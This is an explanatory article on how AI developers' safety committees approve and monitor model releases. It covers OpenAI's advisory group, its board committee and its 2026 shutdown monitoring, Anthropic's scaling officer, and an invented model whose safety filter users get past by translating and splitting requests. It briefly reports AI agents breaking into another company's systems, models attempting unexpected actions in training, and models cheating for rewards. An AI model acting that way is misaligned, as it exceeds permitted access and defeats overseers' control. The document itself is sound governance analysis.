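# Safety committees at AI developers that both approve and monitor deployments

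## What does it mean for one committee to approve and monitor a release?

Companies that develop large AI models test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, before they let customers use it. At some developers, a safety committee decides, or helps decide, whether the results are good enough. The committee is a standing group inside the company with a formal role in release decisions, and its members may be managers or company directors.

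Some of these committees also have duties after a model is released. Their members receive reports of misuse and safeguard failures, and may have the power to withdraw the model. Approval here means deciding that the company may release a model to the public, use it internally, or move it to its next stage. Monitoring means watching a released model and its safeguards for signs that the approval was wrong or is out of date. Members who do both already know the model when a problem arises, which saves time, but they also have to judge whether their own earlier decision was a mistake.

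### Five functions

Company documents often describe all of this with broad verbs such as "oversee" and "review", which can cover at least five different jobs without distinguishing them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, one internal group both oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

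| Function | What it produces | What information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending | Advice, with reasons, that the decider is free to reject | Test results, the testers' doubts, a description of the safeguards |
| Deciding | A yes, a no, or a yes with conditions | The recommendation, any dissent, the company's limits on risk |
| Monitoring | Warnings and regular reports about the model in use | Usage logs, complaints, outside researchers' findings, the conditions of the approval |
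| Recalling | A withdrawal, restriction or pause | A warning, an estimate of the harm from acting and from waiting, a technical means of cutting access |
| Auditing | An opinion on whether others approved and monitored properly | Minutes, raw test data, past warnings and what people did about them |

Written policies can clearly separate recommending from deciding. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, for example, an advisory group recommends and the company's leadership decides. But if managers always follow an advisory group's advice, the group is close to making the decisions itself, and outsiders may not learn how much influence it has until the group and the managers disagree.

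The people who monitor a model can't always restrict or recall it. An analyst may see that a safeguard is failing but have no authority to restrict the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. As Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, a developer cannot take such a model back. Monitoring can still teach the company something for its next release, but for this one the company has to rely almost entirely on the approval decision.

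People use "audit" in two senses. According to Schuett, internal audit in corporate governance is a specific team that evaluates a company's risk management, is independent of senior management and reports to the board of directors. More loosely, the term covers any check by insiders, including a test of a model. A company could therefore call a safety test an internal audit even if the testers worked for the person who wanted to launch. Here, "audit" means a check on approval and monitoring by people who took part in neither.

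Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the section on severe risks from the European Union's voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. The code divides responsibility slightly differently. A developer satisfies the relevant measure if, as appropriate to its risks, it assigns oversight to a board committee or another independent body, day-to-day ownership of the risk to executives who run research or products, support and monitoring to an executive who does not run those businesses, and assurance to someone such as a head of internal audit. This separates the people who build and sell the model from the person who monitors the risk, but it does not separate approval from monitoring, because the executive who monitors also conducts the risk assessments on which approval is based.

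### Release is a series of decisions

The line between approval and monitoring matters more because a release can happen in stages, change over time and begin before the public launch. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available for access or use only by the organisation that developed it. They argue that the most advanced systems will exist inside the developer first, and that some may never leave it. A committee that rules only on public launches would miss this period of internal use. For internal deployment, they propose two dedicated bodies, a board and a team, which would supervise decisions and enforce the company's policies through technical monitoring and human review.

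The system that the committee approved keeps changing after launch. Engineers retrain the model or let it use more computing power on each answer, and a product team connects it to new tools. Users find ways around the safeguards, and Schuett notes that people discover some abilities long after deployment. A better testing method may also show that earlier tests missed something.

The European code treats each of these as a possible reason to reopen the case. In the Future of Life Institute text, a developer must write down before launch why it considers the risks acceptable, how it decided to proceed, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate its justification. It must update its report if one of those conditions occurs, if there is a serious incident, or if the model's abilities or uses change materially. If the developer triggers an update by changing the model, it must finish a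 full new assessment before the change reaches the market. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time". For its most capable models, it must also give the European regulator an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

Under these rules, someone must judge whether a change is material and whether an incident undermines the original reasoning or only embarrasses the company. If the approving committee makes these judgements, it controls when its own decision is reviewed.

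### An invented model on day 40

Suppose a developer has built a model called Alder. The company's five-member safety committee consists of the heads of research, product, security, law and safety. Thirty days before the planned launch, the evaluation team switches off Alder's safeguards and gives it forty hacking exercises, of which it completes fourteen. Under company rules, any model that completes ten or more must have a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. The filter may let through no more than 5 percent of harmful requests.

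Testers then spend two weeks trying to get past the filter. They make 500 attempts and succeed with ten, or 2 percent. One tester asks for two more weeks because the team has written all its attempts in English. The committee considers this and declines. A week before launch, the head of safety recommends release, and the committee votes yes on condition that the filter stays within the 5 percent limit. By then staff have been using Alder to write code for three weeks, under an earlier and quicker approval from the same five people.

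Alder goes on sale on day 0. On day 12, engineers retrain it lightly so that it refuses fewer harmless questions. On day 25, the product team gives it a tool that lets it run programs unattended for several hours. Both changes look small, and nobody takes either one back to the committee.

On day 40, a monitoring analyst finds a forum where users are sharing a trick that involves translating a request and splitting it in two. She samples 200 recent requests that human reviewers have judged harmful and finds that the filter let through 14, or 7 percent, which is above the limit. With a sample of 200, however, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 11 percent, so she cannot be certain that Alder has breached the condition. She warns the committee.

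The committee's members can read the warning in several ways. The trick may be new, in which case the approval was sound when they gave it but is now out of date. The filter may never have worked well outside English, which the two weeks of testing they turned down would have revealed. Or the sample may have been unrepresentative by chance, and the approval still stands. The first reading would lead to an urgent repair, the second to a close review of how the committee weighs test results, and the third to a larger sample and some patience. Whichever reading they choose, they are also judging their own vote of nearly seven weeks earlier.

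### Self-review, role conflict and role ambiguity

That last difficulty is self-review, which means judging work or a decision that one made or approved. The code of ethics published by ACCA, a professional body for accountants, defines a self-review threat as the risk that an accountant will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement on which the present one relies. The earlier judgement may be the accountant's own or that of a colleague in the same organisation. By that standard, the committee would still face the problem if it sent the head of security's deputy to the day-40 meeting. The definition identifies a risk but does not establish how often people stand by a failing decision because they made it, a tendency that psychologists call escalation of commitment.

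ACCA's code lists self-interest as a separate threat. It should be kept separate here too, because a committee member who owns shares in the company has a reason to keep Alder on sale even if she joined on day 39 and never voted on its release.

Role conflict and role ambiguity are concepts from research on work stress. According to QIC-WD's *Role Stress*, a summary of that research, role conflict occurs when the requirements of a work role are incompatible. Role ambiguity occurs when people are unsure what their responsibilities are, what others expect of them, and what counts as success. Researchers commonly measure both with a questionnaire. One item for conflict is "I receive incompatible requests from two or more people". One for ambiguity is "I know what my responsibilities are", where agreement indicates a clear role.

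Alder's committee can face conflicting duties as well as the problem of self-review. Suppose that its charter, the document that sets out its powers, requires it to make launch decisions that product teams can rely on and to restrict models whose safeguards weaken. On day 40, these duties conflict. Restricting the model would break promises to customers over what may be a sampling error, but doing nothing could leave a leaking filter in place. Five new members who had never heard of Alder would face the same conflict, so it is separate from self-review.

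Suppose further that the charter says only that the committee "oversees" released models. The analyst does not know whether to send her warning to the committee or to the head of product. The committee's members do not know whether they may switch off the day-25 tool themselves or must ask the chief executive. Finding out takes four days. The charter's ambiguity causes this delay, which would occur even if everyone involved were impartial and had only one duty.

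These problems need different remedies. The company could remove the ambiguity by rewriting the charter so that warnings go to the committee within a day, and so that the committee must restrict the model whenever a properly drawn sample of at least 200 requests shows more than 5 percent getting through. This would usefully narrow the room for self-serving judgement, but the five people who voted for release would still decide whether the analyst drew her sample properly. Taking away the committee's duty to product teams would ease the role conflict, but the same five people would still be reviewing their own vote.

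Some evidence suggests that written rules help more with role ambiguity than with role conflict. Jackson and Schuler (1985), in *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity*, pooled nine samples totaling 1,300 people and compared how far written rules governed their work with how they described their roles. More rules went with less ambiguity, at a correlation of −0.49 after statistical corrections (on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is none). For role conflict, the correlation was only −0.11, too weak to distinguish reliably from zero. The results varied a lot between samples, and almost all the studies were one-time surveys of individual employees, so they cannot show that the rules produced the clarity. The analysis also did not include self-review, and although its results fit the Alder example, they do not prove anything about committees.

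### Managers, directors and shared committees

How serious these problems are depends partly on who sits on the committee. Managers are there every day, can question the testers directly, and would probably hear the analyst's warning on day 40 itself. But they also tend to be responsible for launches of their own, and they answer to a chief executive who may be able to overrule them.

A board committee consists of directors, who can replace senior executives and so have an authority that no group of managers has. But they usually lack direct knowledge. Non-executive directors work part-time and rely on what executives tell them, as Schuett observes, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. In the Alder case, the directors might learn of the leak on day 60, from a two-page summary by the managers who approved the release. The directors would not be reviewing their own vote, but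 they would be relying on managers who were reviewing theirs. Schuett's case for internal audit starts from this gap in the board's knowledge, since an auditor can tell the board how far to trust a risk officer's report of how large the risk is.

A committee could also be shared between companies, with members from several developers or from a developer and a business partner. Some members would come from outside the firm whose model they judged, so no single chief executive could easily replace the whole committee. But the committee would have limited information, because companies guard their usage logs and unreleased models from competitors. After launch, it would see only what its founding agreement required each company to share. Members might also judge one another's models leniently in the hope of the same treatment. An industry forum where developers compare testing methods is different,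 because it may have no power over any release.

### Four questions to ask

A useful first question about any of these committees is who appoints its members and who can remove them. A manager who owes her seat to the chief executive will find it hard to delay a launch the chief executive wants, even if the committee's charter allows her to.

A committee may have the power to block a public launch, internal deployment, an update like Alder's on day 12, or a new tool like the one on day 25. If its role is only to advise, it can't block any of them. A committee that could veto only the launch would have lost that power on day 0.

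Monitoring also depends on what the committee sees after release. Reading raw logs and warnings directly from analysts is different from reading a quarterly summary, and it matters who writes that summary.

The last question is who checks the committee. Its reviewers should be people who took no part in the approval or the monitoring, can read the minutes and the test data, and report to someone other than the committee. If a company's documents name no reviewers, outsiders should treat the answer as unknown, since an unpublished arrangement may exist. If there are no reviewers, the five managers who approved Alder also make the final judgment on whether they were right to approve it.

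## How do OpenAI's safety committees divide approval and monitoring?

OpenAI splits release decisions between two safety committees and its chief executive. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of managers, recommends whether to release a model, and the chief executive or a person he designates decides. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), made up of directors, oversees the process and can hold back a release. OpenAI's documents describe these roles fairly clearly up to launch day, but are vaguer about who must act when an approved model goes wrong. Rules that OpenAI introduced between August and November 2026 give much of that work to teams outside both committees.

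### Which rules apply

The main text is the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on AI abilities that could cause severe harm. The company defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version, which created SAG, dates from 18 December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in an archive of AI policy documents. Version 2, released in April 2025, tracks three kinds of ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and automating AI research.

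OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had concluded the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by mid-November 2026. Its *Path to Astra*, which announced on 1 September that a model called Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the framework's highest level, still linked to the framework page from April 2025.

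That sequence differs from the one in version 2, where OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Version 2 sets no safeguard standard for Critical models and requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified one. Unless OpenAI had already written a standard privately, it had to work one out while developing the first model that needed it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 explains how the company meets Californian and European law. It adds detail on incidents and reporting but refers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for how the company governs deployments. OpenAI called the older framework "the foundation" when it published the newer one. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework is therefore still the fullest public account of who approves a release, although staff may already follow newer internal rules.

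### One release, from first tests to launch

The first step is to establish whether the framework covers a model. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and AI agents for internal use if they are a substantial advance in capability. It also covers significant changes to an existing model if the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. SAG decides doubtful cases. If Alder, the invented model whose filter began to leak, went through this process, SAG would decide whether its retraining on day 12 and its new tool on day 25 needed new safety reports.

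Alder would then take a set of automated tests. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a danger threshold. Staff put the results and their observations into a Capabilities Report and submit it to SAG. The group isn't bound by the scores. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve outside experts or laboratory studies.

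A model at High, the lower of the two thresholds, could make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical could open a new route with no ready precedent, and it needs safeguards during development as well. If SAG placed Alder at High, staff would write a Safeguards Report listing the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, the remaining risk, and any notable limitations of the information. The evidence would include Alder's 500 attempted break-ins and ten successes. The limitations should include that testers had written every attempt in English.

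OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can recommend release, request more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones or a more restricted release. A tester who wants two more weeks could get them if SAG agreed. But under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, SAG should also keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is a sensible way to avoid pointless delay, but it creates a small role conflict, because the people who judge whether a safeguard is good enough must also try to avoid disrupting the launch schedule.

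The recommendation then goes to OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person he designates. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. It may also act without SAG, which the framework says cannot "filibuster". Under the full framework, SAG only recommends releases. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's public summary of the new version, could suggest that SAG approves them, because it describes recommendations ranging from "approving deployment" to requests for stronger protection.

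The SSC, which comes last, has "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports from leadership. The board of directors may reverse a decision or order a different course where necessary. The framework doesn't require an SSC vote before a launch, so the release goes ahead if the committee stays silent.

### Appointments and disagreements

Leadership appoints SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, even if most members disagree. OpenAI expects the post of chair to rotate. The framework sets no minimum size for the group and doesn't protect members from removal.

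A member who argued against a launch the chief executive wanted could lose her seat when her term ended, without anyone having to dismiss her. But short terms also bring in people who took no part in earlier recommendations. If a model like Alder ran into trouble 14 months after launch, several members might be looking at the case for the first time. They would still be judging their predecessors' work, but they would have less personal reason to defend it.

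OpenAI has some safeguards for dissent. It has committed to recording the reports its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) receives and the group's decisions and reasons. Employees can report suspected breaches of the framework. They can also ask for a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, so an employee could in principle discover that leadership had launched a model against SAG's advice.

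OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not require leadership to tell the board's Safety and Security Committee when it rejects a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, or to give the advisory group its reasons. The committee can ask for the file, but without notice of the rejection it may not know to ask. OpenAI could close this gap by adding one sentence to Appendix B.

### How much of the process runs through SAG

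Besides commenting on individual releases, SAG approves the threat models, which describe how a given ability could lead to severe harm and where the danger threshold lies. It rules on coverage, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and assesses the safeguards. It can choose to seek an independent expert's opinion. It also reviews proposed changes to the framework and, together with the head of the safety organisation, oversees the framework's design, its implementation and compliance with it.

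In the leak on day 40, users got past Alder's filter by translating a request and splitting it in two. If SAG had approved a threat model that assumed attackers would write in English, the error began there and continued when SAG accepted tests in one language as sufficient evidence. An inquiry into whether staff had applied the framework properly would then examine both of SAG's decisions, and SAG would have a leading part in it.

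One argument for keeping these jobs together is that whoever judges a safeguard has to understand the attack it is meant to stop, and the specialists who approved the threat model understand it best. A separate group might test the filter thoroughly against the wrong attack. This supports joining threat models to safeguard assessments, but it does not explain why the same group should also oversee compliance. A weaker argument is that leadership makes the decision, so SAG would formally be reviewing its own advice and not its own approval. But a group whose advice led directly to a release has nearly as much reputation at stake as the person who approved it.

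SAG's role after launch is less clear. The framework states that if OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working as expected, "we" will validate the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. It doesn't specify who would do this, though presumably SAG would, since it judged their sufficiency the first time. If a risk develops rapidly, OpenAI can ask SAG to process a report urgently, and the SAG chair should coordinate with leadership on an immediate response. The framework sets no deadline and no failure rate that triggers a review, and it doesn't give SAG the power to suspend the model itself.

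Approval can also depend on monitoring, because the framework lets OpenAI count the monitoring of users as one of the safeguards that justify a release. Relevant evidence could include how reliably reviewers detect harmful use, or how long engineers take to fix a known jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals. SAG may therefore recommend a release partly because it believes monitoring will catch what the filter misses. If monitoring is too slow, part of the case for approval has failed, even if nobody has yet done any damage. The people who monitor would need a direct way to report this to SAG, and the framework does not specify one.

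Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the written justification that the European code requires before launch is to draw on recommendations from SAG and, "as available and appropriate", outside experts. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed materially.

OpenAI has a separate response plan for incidents. Warnings can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff assess how serious the incident is and notify the appropriate internal teams, then response teams investigate and contain it. Afterwards the company may conduct a retrospective "if needed". The published outline gives SAG no role. If SAG has no role in practice, it has less control over monitoring than the word "oversees" suggests, and the first people to respond may not be those who recommended the release. But the outline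 does not specify who may withdraw a model over a product executive's objection, or who decides whether a retrospective is needed.

### The SSC from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to review the company's safety processes. Its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, whose decisions the committee would have to oversee. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman left, which removed the clearest case of self-review in the company's structure. Management would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. In an update on its voluntary commitments for an AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) confirmed that the SSC oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved.

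The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have contested the change, set conditions for letting it proceed. The SSC had to remain a committee of the nonprofit. It could require safety measures, including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair could not sit on the for-profit company's board but could attend that board's meetings as an observer. California had these terms in a written understanding with OpenAI before it sued the company over its safety record.

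These conditions go further than the Preparedness Framework. In its Appendix B, the SSC reviews and asks for information, while "the Board" reverses decisions. OpenAI wrote that passage before the reorganisation, when it had one main board. It now has at least two, one at the Foundation and one at the for-profit company. The *Frontier Governance Framework* places the SSC under the Foundation's board but still relies on Appendix B for the details. It also says that the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversee the most serious risks for European purposes. The SSC's power to halt should settle a dispute over a launch. It is less clear which board would act if, for example, leadership refused to pay for a safeguard that SAG had called necessary.

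The framework gives leadership the final decision on releases, but the SSC can intervene to stop a model that the chief executive wants to launch. Press reports that describe the SSC as having the "final say" are right only in that sense. None of OpenAI's published rules requires the SSC to vote yes before a launch, so a release can go ahead by default if the committee is too busy or badly informed to object. If directors had to approve each launch, the same problems would delay the release.

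The SSC also combines approval and monitoring, though less tightly than SAG. It hears about a major model before launch, can delay it, and supervises the company's safety practices afterwards. Suppose management had briefed the SSC on Alder and it had raised no objection. When the leak reached the directors on day 60, they would have to ask whether the briefing had been misleading or whether they should have asked about languages other than English. The second answer would embarrass them because, although they had not approved Alder, they had let it launch.

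In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) described the committee's role as "overseeing risk management" and his own as providing expertise and assistance. He did not think OpenAI or the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he estimated that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three years. He also said that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

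A member with those views is less likely to approve a release without proper scrutiny. His expertise also helps, because directors often know too little to question managers effectively. The statement does not cover recusals, where a member steps aside from a decision because of a conflict of interest. Recusals matter more than usual for a committee that works by objecting, since the member who steps aside may be the one who would have objected.

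### New rules for stopping a model

After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI began to write much more specific rules. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, monitoring under these rules starts with classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token, or fragment of text. The classifiers pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and its available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing.

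If the alert points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it goes to safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule covers reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries things and receives rewards) and evaluations, when either involves tools and a model at least as capable as Sol, Astra's predecessor. From 7 August it also covered all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

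This instruction is much clearer than anything in version 2 about a failing safeguard. It gives a time limit, names the teams, and makes a pause the default when they are unsure. With such a rule, Alder's analyst would not have spent four days finding out who could switch off a tool. The research team may well want its training run to continue, so the people deciding are not fully independent. But pausing the run when they are unsure limits the influence of that preference. According to Help Net Security, the teams also do not have to consult SAG or leadership first.

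By October, OpenAI was monitoring all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as employees' use of its coding agent, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI says that in a September incident, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. That response was well within the target, but one case doesn't show how often the system misses something.

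In November OpenAI added a central switch called Control Room. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, each research task has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before it produces output. Once someone stops the task, Control Room refuses permission. The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests until it is working again. A monitoring model can also stop a task without waiting for a person.

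Under the August targets, the human part of the process, an alert and the check that follows, could now take an hour, compared with half a minute for the shutdown. These rules apply mainly to research. Astra was still unreleased when OpenAI extended the August rule to it, so the rule leaves unclear whether the same half-hour limit applies to models already on sale.

After a pause, someone must also approve resuming the work. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after the September incident, and The Insider reports that training restarted on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. It does not identify who authorised the restart. If the person who authorised the original run also judges whether it is safe to continue, they are reviewing their own decision under the added pressure of lost time.

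### Safety cases and stage reviews

The monitoring rules govern interruptions, but OpenAI has also been changing what a team must show before it starts. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI described cases of that quality as an aspiration and was still working on a framework to formalize the practices.

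The guidelines have three parts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*: training models to behave as intended, containing them, and monitoring them. Teams should clean up training data so that models do not earn rewards for cheating, and should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, with set limits that block further training. They should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models run, to find gaps. They should keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, and the monitoring system should be able to page a person on call and pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

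The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but was not sure it would be enough. The Insider reports that any research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification, but does not say who approves it. The division of powers depends largely on who that is. If the research team writes the justification and its own manager signs it, the document would be useful as a record but weak as a check. The unalterable records have a more certain value, because later reviewers could compare the justification with what the agents did.

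OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, gives the broadest description of the new arrangements. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The move to internal deployment is a large step because employees can then connect the model to the wider internet, workplace messages, code and company infrastructure, as ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* noted in its summary of the post.

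OpenAI writes that the determinations from these reviews "may be reviewed" with SAG, and that the SSC oversees them. "May" could mean that SAG is entitled to examine any determination it chooses, or that the staff who run a review consult SAG when they see fit and so control whether it hears about awkward cases. "Reviewed with" could describe either a discussion after which the original decision stands or a review that can overturn it. The wording would also allow the SSC to learn of a determination only after the model has proceeded to the next stage.

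Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, SAG assesses every release in scope, including internal agents that represent a substantial advance. If the new stage reviews are in addition to that duty, the word "may" is an improvement, because it means SAG can also be consulted in lesser cases. If they replace that duty, SAG's guaranteed role has become discretionary. OpenAI's promised rewrite could settle this by listing the determinations that SAG must see before a model advances.

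### Who holds which power

Auditing is the function described in the least detail. The *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for a yearly assessment of its own adequacy, based on factors that OpenAI's legal staff consider, and for a plan to correct any failure to follow the European code. Outside auditors test the company's security controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that four outside organisations have also agreed to assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside. None of these measures establishes a standing internal auditor to check the decisions of SAG or the SSC.

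The table combines the Preparedness Framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the attorneys general's conditions and the arrangements of August to November 2026.

| Function | Who holds it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending | SAG, for every release that the Preparedness Framework covers | Whether SAG must also see the determination at each stage review |
| Deciding | The chief executive or his designee; the SSC can delay or halt a release, and the board can reverse a decision | Who makes the determination at a stage review, who approves a safety case, and which board Appendix B now means |
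| Monitoring | Automated systems and human responders in research and internal use; incident response teams for a wider range of incidents; SAG and the SSC at a distance | Who must tell SAG or the SSC that a safeguard is failing, and how quickly |
| Recalling | Safety, security and research teams for training runs and evaluations; leadership or the board for a released model, by inference from their general powers | Who can withdraw a released model without asking leadership, and who can restart a paused one |
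| Auditing | Outside auditors for security controls; four outside organisations for selected models and safeguards | Whether anyone independent reviews the decisions of SAG and the SSC |

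## How do other AI developers arrange the same decisions?

At Anthropic, the officer in charge of safety policy helps make the final decision on a release, while OpenAI's SAG can only make recommendations. Anthropic's arrangement gives safety staff more power before a launch, but the officer who approves the safeguards then also oversees them. Microsoft has shared a review board with OpenAI. A study of twelve developers' published policies gives partial information about Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI.

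### Who approves a release at Anthropic

The rules come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The main document under the policy is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models and some that only its staff use. It describes what the models can do, how they might contribute to a catastrophe and how well the safeguards work, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

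Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. It then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

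So the directors and trustees normally hear about a decision after the two officials have made it. The exception concerns marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If this argument plays a "major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Requiring more votes here makes sense, because almost any developer could claim that a rival would have released something similar anyway. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the role was major, and if the chief executive and the RSO do, they also decide whether they need approval from the board and the Trust.

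Anthropic can release a model between Risk Reports, but it must publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish the analysis, and staff may have been using the model for weeks by then.

The RSO's duties include approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions, so the officer presumably also approves launches between reports. The policy does not set out the chief executive's role in such a launch or define "relevant". If Anthropic had built Alder, the invented model from earlier, the RSO would probably have approved its launch but might never have heard about the retraining on day 12 or the new tool on day 25.

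### Does the officer decide or challenge?

In risk management, challenging a decision means questioning the people who make it without being responsible for it. The RSO both challenges and makes decisions, but has more power in making them. Besides approving releases, the officer oversees how Anthropic carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources, and decides how to interpret the policy where its meaning is unclear. The officer also reviews major contracts and receives reports that colleagues may have broken the rules. The RSO and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, which the board approves in consultation with the Trust.

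Joint approval could give the RSO a veto over launches, but the policy does not specify what happens if the two officials disagree or who appoints and removes the RSO.

The arrangement creates a difficulty when a safeguard fails. Suppose Alder's filter blocked help with biological weapons instead of cyberattacks, which the policy's thresholds do not cover. Anthropic has committed to keeping its protections against biological weapons at least as strong over time, so the analyst who finds the leak on day 40 could report a possible breach of the policy. She could choose between several recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If she chose the RSO, the RSO would be investigating the failure of a safeguard they had approved.

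The policy partly addresses this. If a report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. But a warning about a leaking filter doesn't look like a complaint about anyone's conduct, so the analyst's report could easily take the ordinary route. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports of possible breaches, and prompt notice if the company substantiates one that involves a material safety risk. This protects against a report disappearing, but the directors would still depend on management to investigate whether it was true.

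The Risk Report also involves self-review. When Anthropic starts using a risky model internally between two reports, the next report must discuss how it made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. The chief executive and the RSO then approve the report, including its judgement of a decision that at least one of them probably made. People who might disagree can still see the reasoning, because at least 200 employees must receive the full report and the public receives a redacted version.

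### Monitoring and recall at Anthropic

The policy describes monitoring tools in more detail than the people who do the monitoring. It lists classifiers, access restrictions, attempts by testers to break the safeguards, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and intelligence about attackers. Plans from October 2024, kept on the policy's history page (Anthropic, 2026), describe how these might work together. One set of classifiers would filter requests and answers immediately, and another would examine them more thoroughly afterwards. Staff who found a new jailbreak would retrain the classifiers or, if they had no fix ready, change the model's instructions. Human reviewers would handle the difficult cases.

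Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has sections on a review before internal deployment and on monitoring employees' use of models. Some of the monitoring tools detect problems afterwards and others block actions, so monitoring does not depend on the RSO reading logs. The policy does not specify who must tell the RSO that a safeguard is failing, or how soon. If the company departs from the safeguards described in a Risk Report, it must track noteworthy changes and report them, but generally in a later Risk Report, which could be months away.

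The policy also names nobody who can withdraw a released model. The chief executive and the RSO can presumably reverse deployment plans, since they decide on them. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that chief executive Dario Amodei had announced a stop to the general release of new advanced models so that the company's safety and security measures could keep up. The policy would not have required a board vote for this. The pause holds back future approvals but does not withdraw the models that customers already use.

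Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund were concerned that this made an unsafe release more likely. But they accepted one of Anthropic's arguments for the change, that the old rule gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Without the rule, more depends on the judgement of the two people who approve the Risk Report, and on whether anyone else can overrule them.

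### The board and the Trust

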